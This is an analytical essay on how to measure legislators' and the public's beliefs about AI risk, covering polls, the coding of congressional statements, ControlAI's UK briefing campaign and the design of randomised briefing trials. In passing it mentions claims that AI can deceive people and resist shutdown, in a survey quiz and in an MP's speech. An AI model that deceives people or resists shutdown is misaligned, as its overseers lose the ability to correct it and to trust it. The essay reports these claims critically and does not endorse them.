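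The way a pollster groups answers can have a similar effect. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025. On a five-point scale, 48.6% chose one of the two highest levels of risk to society. Another 37% chose "somewhat risky", so a pollster could also report that about 86% see some risk. Counted the same way, 75% see some benefit. It is also unclear how the top two answers were labelled, since they appear as "very or extremely risky" in the summary but as "mostly" and "very" risky in the table. More people might choose "mostly risky" because it is milder.

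### Sponsors, and a quiz about AI

A week earlier, the firm Bryson Gillette had surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. Before answering, respondents read a long description that mentioned "enormous benefits" and said that many researchers believe AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks".

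Eom and colleagues instead introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and software that recommends music. In their survey, only about 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits. Respondents may have answered both surveys honestly, but the results are hard to compare because one survey concerns a technology that does not yet exist and the other includes recommendation software. The sponsor probably influences results mainly through such choices of subject and description.

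Polls that weren't run by safety groups have also found plenty of worry about AI, including the Annenberg survey and a British poll for the Tony Blair Institute. In the British poll, 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity, according to MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025). The institute, a think tank, considers public distrust an obstacle to economic growth through AI, so it would presumably have preferred the opposite result, which makes this one more credible.

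Bryson Gillette also asked respondents which of 16 things AI can already do. About 24% got at least 12 right. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it can take action to avoid being shut down. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

Part of the link between quiz scores and concern comes from the quiz itself, so the link may not show that learning about AI makes people more concerned. The quiz gives points for saying that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, and people who already fear AI are more likely to say so, whether or not they know of any evidence. A fairer comparison of knowledge and worry would leave out such items. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to have views like those of the low scorers,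 including more support for letting companies develop AI freely. Self-described expertise may therefore be a poor guide to what someone knows.

### The public and the experts

A proper comparison of the public with experts requires asking both groups the same question, with the same answer options, at roughly the same time. Most of these polls have no such match. Jacobson and colleagues designed their survey of state legislators well, copying many questions word for word from an earlier survey of the public and experts. Researchers could do the same today to find out whether legislators are closer to the public or to experts.

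Experts did much better than the public in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but both groups seem to have underestimated the pace of AI. In March 2026 a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is weaker evidence than the experts' written forecasts, because people often misremember what they used to expect.

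### Which surveys measure calibration

Only Friedman's study measures calibration. A few of the others contain answers that someone could score later, and the rest record opinions.

| Survey | What it measures | Whether anyone can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Calibration on world affairs | Already scored |
| Punchbowl News, November 2025 | Forecasts in words, and opinions | At the end of 2026, after turning the words into numbers |
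| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Probabilities, dates and opinions | By 2036 for loss of control, if the question had a clear definition |
| Bryson Gillette | Factual knowledge and opinions | Yes for accuracy, but not for calibration, because the quiz did not ask how sure people were |
| Hatz and colleagues, Jacobson and colleagues, Appraise, HillFaith | Opinions of officials, legislators and staff | No |
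| Annenberg Public Policy Center, AI Policy Institute, Eom and colleagues | Opinions of the public | No |

A legislature could easily run the missing test of whether its members are calibrated about AI. Friedman needed about twenty minutes per class to administer his survey, process the answers and send each person their results, and he has published the code. A training course for new members and staff could use thirty statements about AI with known answers, such as whether any federal law requires companies to test a model before release. Each statement would be reversed for half the participants. Legislators have good reason to fear a public score, so each person should receive only their own results and the group averages.

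## Reading legislators' views from the public record

Few legislators answer surveys, but they make speeches, post online, sponsor bills and vote. Researchers use these records to identify which dangers a legislator mentions and which policies they support. They can seldom tell from the records whether a legislator is calibrated, because legislators rarely attach a probability or a date to what they say in public.

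### From a speech to a score

To infer legislators' views from the public record, researchers collect statements, define categories, score each statement or person, and check the scores. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) did this unusually carefully in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, which studies how parties in 33 national parliaments talk about AI and work.

They gathered about 1.5 million speeches from January 2023 to April 2026 and searched them for words about AI and automation, which left 19,411. They kept the search broad because a later step could remove irrelevant speeches but couldn't recover missed ones. They then used a language model to review these speeches and identified 5,317 that connected AI to work.

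The researchers took their categories from political theory rather than from differences they had already noticed between parties. They scored a speaker's diagnosis (AI as a threat to workers or as an opportunity) separately from the proposed response (regulation, investment, training or compensation). A minister who fears job losses but wants to subsidise AI would count under both "threat" and "investment". A single scale from anti-AI to pro-AI would put the same minister in the middle, next to people with no strong view.

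The researchers gave the language model each speech in its original language but withheld the speaker's party. This makes the model less likely to code a vague sentence as alarmed because a left-wing politician said it. The protection is incomplete because speakers often mention their own party.

To check the model's labels, a person coded whether each of 538 speeches concerned AI and work, and the labels matched 97.8% of these judgements. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, and agreement fell to 85.8%.

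Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. If two coders each label 90% of legislators "not worried" at random, they will agree on about 82% of them. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the difficult speeches, agreement was 85.8% and chance alone would have produced about 55.8%, so kappa was (0.858 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558), or 0.68. For the main sample it was 0.95.

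Chueri and Törnberg found that parties differ little in how often they discuss AI and work, but a lot in what they say. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis described a threat, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described an opportunity.

### Two counts of Congress

Attempts to do the same for the US Congress have been checked much less. *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in January, describes spending a few hundred dollars to have one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search for every member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China.

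In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site NOTUS, classified legislators as "critical", "positive" or "mixed" on AI based on their statements and bills. She rated nearly 70% of Republicans positive and nearly 60% of Democrats critical. Fewer than 15% of each party fell into the opposite category.

| | Roe | NOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Who coded | AI models, with spot checks by Roe | A journalist, with corrections from members' offices |
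| Main question | Does the member take human-level AI seriously? | Is the member critical of AI or positive about it? |
| Result | About 20 members do | Most Republicans positive, most Democrats critical |
| Party split | None obvious | Large |
| Members not scored | 151 | About 280 |

These results are compatible, because a member can expect human-level AI and still want the United States to build it as fast as possible. Rep. Rick Crawford, a Republican, is on Roe's list of people who take AGI seriously, and Roe describes him as concerned only about losing a race to China. Ted Lieu is on the same list and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". The two would probably fall into different NOTUS categories.

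Roe's list names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. Roe describes nine of the Democrats as at least partly concerned about safety, but only four of the Republicans, one of them with a "maybe". Most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were also Democrats. The January data therefore already showed a party difference in concern rather than awareness.

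Some of the gap that NOTUS found may reflect which party was in power. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties speak more favourably about AI than opposition parties do, after allowing for ideology, country and year. In June 2026 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so Democrats may sound less critical when they next run an economy that depends on AI investment.

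Both databases also have problems with their definitions. Mathur usually counted sponsoring a bill for more safeguards as a sign of being critical, and gave the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state AI rules, as an example. But a member might support that bill because they believe states should make their own laws. Mathur's example of a sceptical statement came from Senator Ron Wyden, who warned that without new rules on AI the executive branch could override people's privacy. Wyden was criticising what a government might do with AI, and someone who likes the technology could do that too.

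Roe's scale for China gives 0 both to members who never mention the country and to members who think it is irrelevant to AI. It gives 100 only to those for whom China is the sole motive. A member who is terrified of Chinese AI and equally worried about unemployment would get 50, the same as one who mentions both in passing.

Roe also noticed that moderates seemed less worried about existential risk than members at either political extreme. A reader suggested that this might only be because there are fewer moderates. If 5% of each group is very worried, a graph of 400 strong partisans and 40 moderates will show 20 worried partisans and only two worried moderates. Roe agreed that the pattern might not be real.

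In November, Amram (2026) found in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* that 42 senators and 120 House members of the next Congress had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Roe had listed about 20 people in January. Many members did speak out in September, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. But Amram asked about catastrophic risk rather than AGI, used a different grading scheme, and counted the members of a newly elected Congress. Working out how much of the increase is real would require applying one set of rules to the statements from both dates.

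Amram's figures are also a poor basis for comparing the two chambers. They amount to 42% of senators and 28% of House members, but Claude did the initial grading, and Amram then checked the grades for almost every senator but for fewer House members.

### Offices that disputed their label

Mathur emailed every member to ask whether their category was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Mathur had originally put a dozen more Democrats in the "critical" group, but their communications staff said the word oversimplified the members' views. Only one Democrat in the "positive" group objected. The only Republican office that asked for a different category thought "mixed" was not positive enough.

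A dozen people are about 9% of the 134 Democrats in the database, so roughly 68% of the Democrats were rated critical before the complaints, about the same as the share of Republicans rated positive. Mathur concluded that Republicans had embraced AI more confidently than Democrats had opposed it. That may be right, but the published percentages show this difference only because those offices complained.

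Dave Min was one of the Democrats whose category changed. At a roundtable in the spring, he said that if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands", according to his office's website. In reply to Mathur, he called AI innovation "exciting in so many ways" and then mentioned safety and the potentially huge effects on workers. Mathur changed Min's category to "mixed".

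This is evidence that members choose their public words strategically. If the original labels had just contained random mistakes, we would expect Republicans to have asked to move towards the centre too. Members also have reasons to care how they sound. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a questionnaire in which the advocacy group Public First Action asks candidates for their positions on AI. The group has ties to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Millions of dollars are available to candidates who give the favoured answers, though rival super PACs favour different ones.

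The evidence is not conclusive, because "critical" may sound more hostile than "positive" sounds friendly, and some offices may have been correcting a real mistake. Min's statements don't contradict each other, since he could find AI exciting and still fear the upheaval it may cause. His warning also isn't necessarily more sincere than his later statement, because alarm can be good politics too. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*, Rep. Yvette Clarke calls AI "the next frontier of policymaking".

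A reader of Roe's post who works in politics advised comparing what members say with how they vote. A member can express concern about a problem and then oppose every bill that addresses it, because every bill has flaws to complain about. But votes are often less informative than this advice suggests. The House passed the Take It Down Act, a law against nonconsensual intimate images, by 409 to 2, so that vote barely distinguishes one member from another. Sponsoring a bill shows more commitment than voting for a popular one, but members may sponsor a bill knowing it will never pass.

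### What state committees leave out

Committee reports are less influenced by any one politician's wish to look good. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks mentioned in reports by AI committees in 18 US states with those in research on human-computer interaction (the study of how people use and are affected by computers) and related fields. It takes the research risks from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents.

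| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| AI that works less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The paper's figure for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is 13% of reports in the text but 16% in the table. Two of the 18 reports would be 11% and three would be 17%, so 13% is impossible. The correct number is probably three reports.

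The largest gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each report independently had a 48% chance of mentioning AI with its own goals, the probability that all 18 would omit it is about 1 in 130,000. The researchers counted even brief mentions, so these committees apparently did not publish a single sentence on the danger that most worried Bengio and Russell when they testified to the Senate in 2023.

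Migineishvili and colleagues see gaps like this as a failing in the reports. They also found that the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. But how often a risk appears in research is a poor guide to how much legislators should stress it. The repository collects documents that classify AI risks, and a good classification includes every risk its writers can think of. Committees have narrower tasks. Wisconsin's task force studied the workforce, and Oklahoma's wrote a strategy for state agencies, so neither had much reason to discuss weapons. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance in the comparison.

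A mention also doesn't show how likely or serious a risk is, and other measures of research opinion give different results. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, only 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Someone who preferred that measure might think the committees had their priorities about right.

The reports are also old. At least 13 of the 18 date from 2024 or earlier, and Vermont's appeared in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They cannot show what state legislators think after the events of 2026.

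The comparison is more useful as a checklist. A cyberattack can shut down a state's hospitals or benefit offices, so a committee that leaves cyberattacks out should be able to explain why. A state might reasonably leave it to Congress to address AI that pursues its own goals, but that should be a deliberate choice. A fairer measure would account for how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, and how much a state could do about it. Experts would disagree about these estimates, but a reader could at least see where they disagreed.

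### Checks before trusting a score

A second coder should score a sample of the statements, including difficult cases, without seeing the first coder's answers. In the study of state reports, one person applied the final categories to all 18, and the other researchers reviewed the findings. The paper attributes recommendations to Alaska, although the researchers found no AI committee there. The recommendations probably belong to Arkansas, which the paper abbreviates as "AK". Roe spot-checked GPT-4o's scores and agreed with a reader that a full verification would be good. Using another AI model for this is inexpensive, but models can make the same mistakes, so a person should check some of the scores too.

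Every statement needs a date, because a database that combines quotes from different years would not reflect the views in Congress at any one time. Jacobson and colleagues describe early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan, and in 2024 a House task force with 12 members from each party endorsed 85 recommendations on AI. By June 2026, one Democrat was telling NOTUS that much of this cooperation had "ground to a halt". The setting also matters, since a member may speak differently at a roundtable than in a reply to a journalist.

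Researchers should treat silence as missing data. A member with no recorded statements on AI may be undecided, uninterested or cautious, so giving that person a score of zero is a guess. For example, NOTUS sorted 118 of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress and found about 80 of them positive. The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the others are positive, to 86%, if all of them are. It is probably not near either extreme, but members who talk about AI may well have stronger views than those who don't.

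Awareness, concern and policy preference need separate scores. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, Newsweek has placed every member of Congress on one line from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster". A single line cannot show why two sceptics might vote differently. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation, and both camps could count as critical of AI. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, identifies two possible alliances across party lines. One would unite progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who want to restrain technology companies, and the other would unite members of both parties who want faster adoption.

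If the scores had been separate, Mathur might not have had to move Min. Both of Min's statements show that he expects AI to have large effects and is concerned about them, although only the second mentions workers. Neither mentions extinction or names a policy, so a careful coder would leave those two scores blank until Min said more.

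## Testing whether a briefing changed anything

Public records show what legislators said after a briefing, but not whether they said it because of the briefing. To find out, researchers have to compare them with similar legislators who had no briefing and decide which kind of change to look for.

| Outcome | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A legislator learns that nobody programs AI systems to deceive their users | Factual questions |
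| Belief | The legislator's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI rises from 2% to 5% | Probabilities from before and after |
| Public position | The legislator signs a statement or sponsors a bill | Public records |
| Law | The legislature passes the bill | The statute book |

Any of these can change without the others. A legislator may learn a lot about AI and still think a catastrophe is just as unlikely as before. Public positions can change for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which lobbyists won legislators' public support by taking their staff to dinner, but not by lobbying the staff in the capitol building.

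A signature on ControlAI's British campaign statement is a public position and doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is. Signatories acknowledge that prominent scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of that risk. They also agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that the government should deliver on its promise of binding regulation. A legislator who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign because governments should keep their promises, and one who puts it at 20% could refuse because they distrust regulation. ControlAI does not report asking legislators for an estimate before the meeting, so a signatory who is very worried may already have been worried beforehand.

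### ControlAI's 125 signatures

The most detailed assessment of a briefing campaign on AI is the 2026 post that lgonza co-wrote. ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. Sixteen months later its campaign had 125 signatories, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign later signed.

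These figures imply that many of the signatures did not come from briefings. If 160 meetings were all with different people who had not yet backed the campaign, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47, more than a third of the total, would have to come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. The actual number of meetings was "more than 160", but it would take about 258 to get all 125 signatures at that rate. Since dozens of legislators apparently signed without hearing the briefing, some of the 78 would probably have signed without it too.

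The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, three of which are shown in the table. Zero Hour wants a law on climate and nature, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a binding climate law.

| Campaign | Legislators | Months | Legislators per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | About 2.9 |
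| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

If only ControlAI's MPs are counted, it recruited legislators about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. About 46 of its signatories were MPs, since its Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two Houses. With peers and members of the devolved legislatures included, ControlAI was about twice as fast as Zero Hour and slightly faster than the People's Pledge, but the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs. Peers never face voters, so signing may be less politically risky for them.

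Averages over periods of different length also favour the shorter campaign, because the most willing legislators tend to sign first. Zero Hour's average covers five and a half years. ControlAI's pace has already fallen. Its campaign passed 100 signatories in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. That is about eight a month for the first year, but the campaign gained about five a month over the next five months. The figure was still "more than 125" in late July 2026, according to Ahmed (2026), *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

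The best argument for ControlAI is that its subject was new. Few British legislators had heard of superintelligence in 2024, whereas 61% of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, and Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. The Big Ask's supporters also made only a small commitment, since signing an early day motion just adds an MP's name to a list. Persuading 46 MPs to endorse a statement about extinction may well have been harder than persuading 412 to support action on climate change, but nobody has measured how much harder.

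The post goes further and concludes that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign, but its own figures contradict this. ControlAI had nine to fifteen staff, while the People's Pledge had four to six in total and Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament. The writers belong to a group with close ties to ControlAI, and they chose the comparison campaigns by hand when they already knew ControlAI's result. But the campaigns they chose were well known and fairly successful, which set a high standard.

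The main problem is that there was no control group, which a different set of comparators would not fix. Legislators who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, so their rate of signing is weak evidence about the rest of Parliament. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list also sent legislators more than 10,000 emails, which led to five to ten signatures, according to the post.

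Interest in AI was rising at the same time. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) records an MP telling the Commons in December 2025 that it was "profoundly disappointing" that the government planned no AI bill for that session. If rising interest had produced most of the signatures, they should have come faster over time, but they came more slowly. However, the slowdown may have occurred because ControlAI ran short of easy recruits or spent more time on legislation.

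Andrea writes that the campaign has "proven" that it works to engage democratic institutions directly on extinction risk. The campaign has shown that a small group can collect many legislators' signatures on an unfamiliar subject, but it is still unknown whether the briefings changed what those legislators believe.

### What happened in Parliament

ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. It also advised on an amendment and drafted a bill, so its influence on those texts is easy to trace. It is much harder to tell whether the briefings made other legislators more likely to support the amendment or the bill.

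The debates put the subject on the record but did not commit the government to anything. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government answered a question in the Lords by describing superintelligence as the subject of "ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable". A week later a minister said the government would "legislate where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026).

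In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, if an AI system had contributed to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Ministers would have to explain any order to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would need secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises, and the government would report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

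An MP could support this amendment even if they thought superintelligence was impossible, because the power would also cover an ordinary AI system that helped to disable the electricity grid. This breadth probably made sponsors easier to find, and it makes sponsorship weak evidence of what an MP believes about extinction.

The amendment was on the list for debate when the bill returned to the Commons on 16 June. MPs voted down three other amendments and then passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They never voted on the shutdown power, and a backbench amendment that nobody puts to a vote normally lapses. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that the bill was in committee in the Lords in early September.

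By then, Lord Clement-Jones had proposed giving the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, powers to set standards, inspect and enforce (UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026)). ControlAI lists him among its supporters, but he also advises a law firm on AI policy. He might have made the same proposal without meeting ControlAI.

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a more ambitious proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict work that could lead to it, and create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison sentences. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, such private members' bills very rarely become law because they get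 little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. The government has refused to back this one, though it is "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Introducing the bill, Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". This is more defensible than the claim in ControlAI's briefings that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, because people may later learn how. But he then said that such an AI would resist being shut down and would be uncontrollable, stating forecasts as facts. A campaigner would count the speech as a success, but someone who wanted Parliament to be well calibrated would want to know how likely Sobel thinks this outcome is and how many experts he thinks would disagree.

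The campaign has changed public positions and produced two legislative texts, but neither text had become law by early September. If one does, events, rather than the campaign, may be much of the reason. Sobel called for government action in July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and described that month's events as "an early warning shot" (Sobel).

### Experiments on legislators

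Researchers can separate the effect of information from that of events by randomly choosing who receives the information. The largest such experiment on AI took place in late 2021, when Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023).

The emails came in six versions. Some contained a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of these three types had one version stressing technological competition and one stressing ethics.

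Schiff and Schiff then measured whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, or registered for or attended an AI webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased this engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and the researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. Ethics attracted as much interest as competition. Schiff and Schiff (2024) later added in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that this was true regardless of party. Offices in states with no AI laws engaged more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

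These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 3% of offices had engaged with the control emails, a 34% increase would bring the share to 4%. Part of the increase may also be due to the links themselves, because a fact sheet or a story about AI is probably more tempting to click on than an organisation's website.

The experiment measured attention, which comes before any of the four outcomes. A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an intern, was curious, but not that they read the page, believed it or told the legislator. The experiment is still useful to a briefer deciding how to begin an email. But a story about one wrongful arrest, however well it attracts attention, does not show how often facial recognition fails.

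Experiments on other subjects have tested briefings themselves. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked as an intern for the veterans' caucus of a state legislature and briefed 76 legislators one-to-one. Zelizer briefed each legislator on four bills, chosen at random from sixteen about veterans. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about and 8.1% of the others.

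One of the sixteen bills had a serious drafting error, and the briefings covered it critically. Legislators briefed on this bill were 16 percentage points less likely to co-sponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. These estimates are rough because only about a quarter of the 76 legislators were briefed on it. But they suggest that legislators responded to the content. If they had only been pleased by the attention, support for the flawed bill should have risen too.

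Camp and colleagues tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. In the same legislature, a staff member and a citizen advocate gave the same information about veterans' bills to different legislators, again chosen at random. The advocate, a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators, met 22 of the 24 assigned to him.

| Who gave the briefing | Bills co-sponsored | Estimated effect after adjustment | Standard error |
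|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | – | – |
| Citizen advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 points | 2.1 |
| Legislative staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 points | 3.1 |

This experiment provides only weak support for Camp and colleagues' conclusion that legislators trusted the staffer more, though the conclusion is plausible. By chance, the staffer's briefings covered the two most popular bills more often. After adjustment for this, the staffer's effect is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the difference between the staffer and the advocate is about as uncertain. Zelizer's earlier experiment is better evidence that a staffer can change legislators' positions, because it had a similar estimate (5.0 points) and a smaller standard error (1.7).

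In three more experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research and asked them to post a message of support on Twitter. This had no detectable effect. Very few legislators posted anything, and in the last experiment none of the 196 did, so only a large effect would have been visible.

Like the citizen advocate, ControlAI comes from outside the legislature and wants something from it. The advocate's experience shows that an outsider can get into nearly every office without changing what legislators do. However, he sought support for bills that legislators were already familiar with, and an outsider may have more influence on a subject they have never considered. None of these experiments measured what legislators believed.

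### A trial with 200 offices

A fair test of AI briefings would take 200 offices that have agreed to a meeting and randomly assign 100 to be briefed now and 100 three months later. Every office would answer a short questionnaire when it agrees to the meeting and again just before the second group's briefings begin. Events such as the Hugging Face attack would affect both groups, so a difference between their second set of answers would be due to the briefing or to chance.

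Nobody loses a briefing in this design, so a campaign group should find it easier to accept. Congress is large enough for this, and Kalla and Broockman have already run a randomised experiment on meeting requests to 191 congressional offices (*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*).

Suppose the main outcome is knowledge of expert opinion. Each office estimates the median probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, first if AI progress is slow and then if it is rapid. The actual medians were 2% and 10%, and an answer counts as correct if both estimates are within a factor of two. Perhaps 10% of the offices still waiting for a briefing would answer correctly, compared with 25% of the briefed ones.

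With 100 offices in each group, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100), or about 5.3 percentage points. The expected difference of 15 points is 2.85 standard errors. A conventional test requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, and the result would exceed that about 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power.

If the briefing raised the share from 10% to only 15%, a trial of 200 offices would have about a one in five chance of detecting the change. An 80% chance would take almost 1,400 offices, and Congress has only 535 voting members. A null result from 200 offices would therefore rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Zelizer could detect a difference of about five points because each legislator provided sixteen observations, one for each bill. An AI trial could also collect several observations per office by asking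 about several topics and covering a random selection of them in each briefing.

If the organisers randomised first and only half of the 100 selected offices accepted a meeting, the expected difference would shrink to 7.5 points and power would fall to about 34%. Comparing only the offices that accepted with the whole waiting group would have the same problem as ControlAI's 48.5%. Randomising after offices accept would avoid this, but the result would apply only to offices willing to meet.

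Some offices will not complete the second questionnaire. If a quarter of each group drops out, power falls to about 69%, so the organisers should recruit about 270 offices to end up with 200. Surveys of legislators get few replies, and the one by Jacobson and colleagues had answers from only 129 state legislators. Putting five questions on the form that confirms the meeting would probably get a better response. Someone other than the briefer should collect the second set of answers and keep them confidential, because legislators may otherwise give the answer they think the briefer wants.

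A briefing can also influence legislators who didn't attend it. In Zelizer's research, sharing an office with a briefed colleague had nearly 80% as much effect as being briefed directly. An effect that large would make the briefed and unbriefed groups look alike even if the briefing worked. Members who share staff or work closely together should therefore be assigned to the same group, and the second questionnaire can include a question about whether anyone in the office has heard about the briefing from a colleague.

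The briefings also have to happen quickly. ControlAI, with little more than one full-time employee, took about nine months to brief roughly 90 congressional offices, whereas Zelizer, working inside the legislature, met 74 legislators in three weeks. A small group could recruit 20 offices at a time, brief ten of them within a month, and compare them only with the other ten.

The organisers should publish their hypotheses and main outcome in advance, so that they cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards. *The As-If Machine* (2026) did this for two experiments that tested whether an AI tool could make distant policy risks feel close to members of the public. With 300 people in each group, each experiment had 80% power to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. A briefing trial with 100 offices in each group would have the same power to detect a difference of about 0.40 standard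 deviations, which is a substantial change in belief.

Those experiments also had a placebo group, which used the same tool to imagine meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. In a trial with legislators, offices waiting for the briefing could get an equally friendly meeting about another subject, such as AI and copyright. This would show whether the content of the briefing mattered, but it would double the number of meetings.

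As a secondary outcome, the organisers could measure public positions by counting speeches, written questions and sponsored bills in the three months before the waiting offices get their briefing. Enacted legislation can't be an outcome because the briefed and waiting offices belong to the same legislature, so it would be the same for both groups.

Zelizer did not tell legislators that he would study their public records, though party and caucus leaders approved the research. Researchers who ask offices for private estimates need each office's consent. The briefing should also be accurate and reasonably complete, since a one-sided briefing to 100 offices could affect policy.

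### Towards the evidence, not just upwards

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed state and local policymakers to find out whether they update their positions in response to expert evidence. Where the right answer is known, a trial of AI briefings could measure how far each legislator's answer is from the evidence before and after the briefing. This is a better standard than counting any rise in concern as a success, as a campaign worried about extinction might.

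The panel's median for the case of rapid progress is 10%. Suppose three legislators estimate that median. The table shows made-up answers before a briefing, after a balanced one and after an alarming one.

| | Before | After a balanced briefing | After an alarming briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator who starts low | 1% | 8% | 30% |
| Legislator who starts at the median | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Legislator who starts high | 40% | 15% | 60% |
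| Average answer | 17% | 11% | 43% |
| Average distance from 10% | 13 points | 2 points | 33 points |

The balanced briefing made the legislators less concerned when judged by the average answer, and the alarming one worked very well. But the balanced briefing removed most of their error when judged by distance, while the alarming one more than doubled it. A reassuring briefing that moved everyone to 1% would also do badly on distance, leaving an average error of 9 points. That is still better than where they started, because the legislator who began high was so wrong that even a misleading briefing could help. The report of such a trial should therefore show separate results for people who started low and people who started high.

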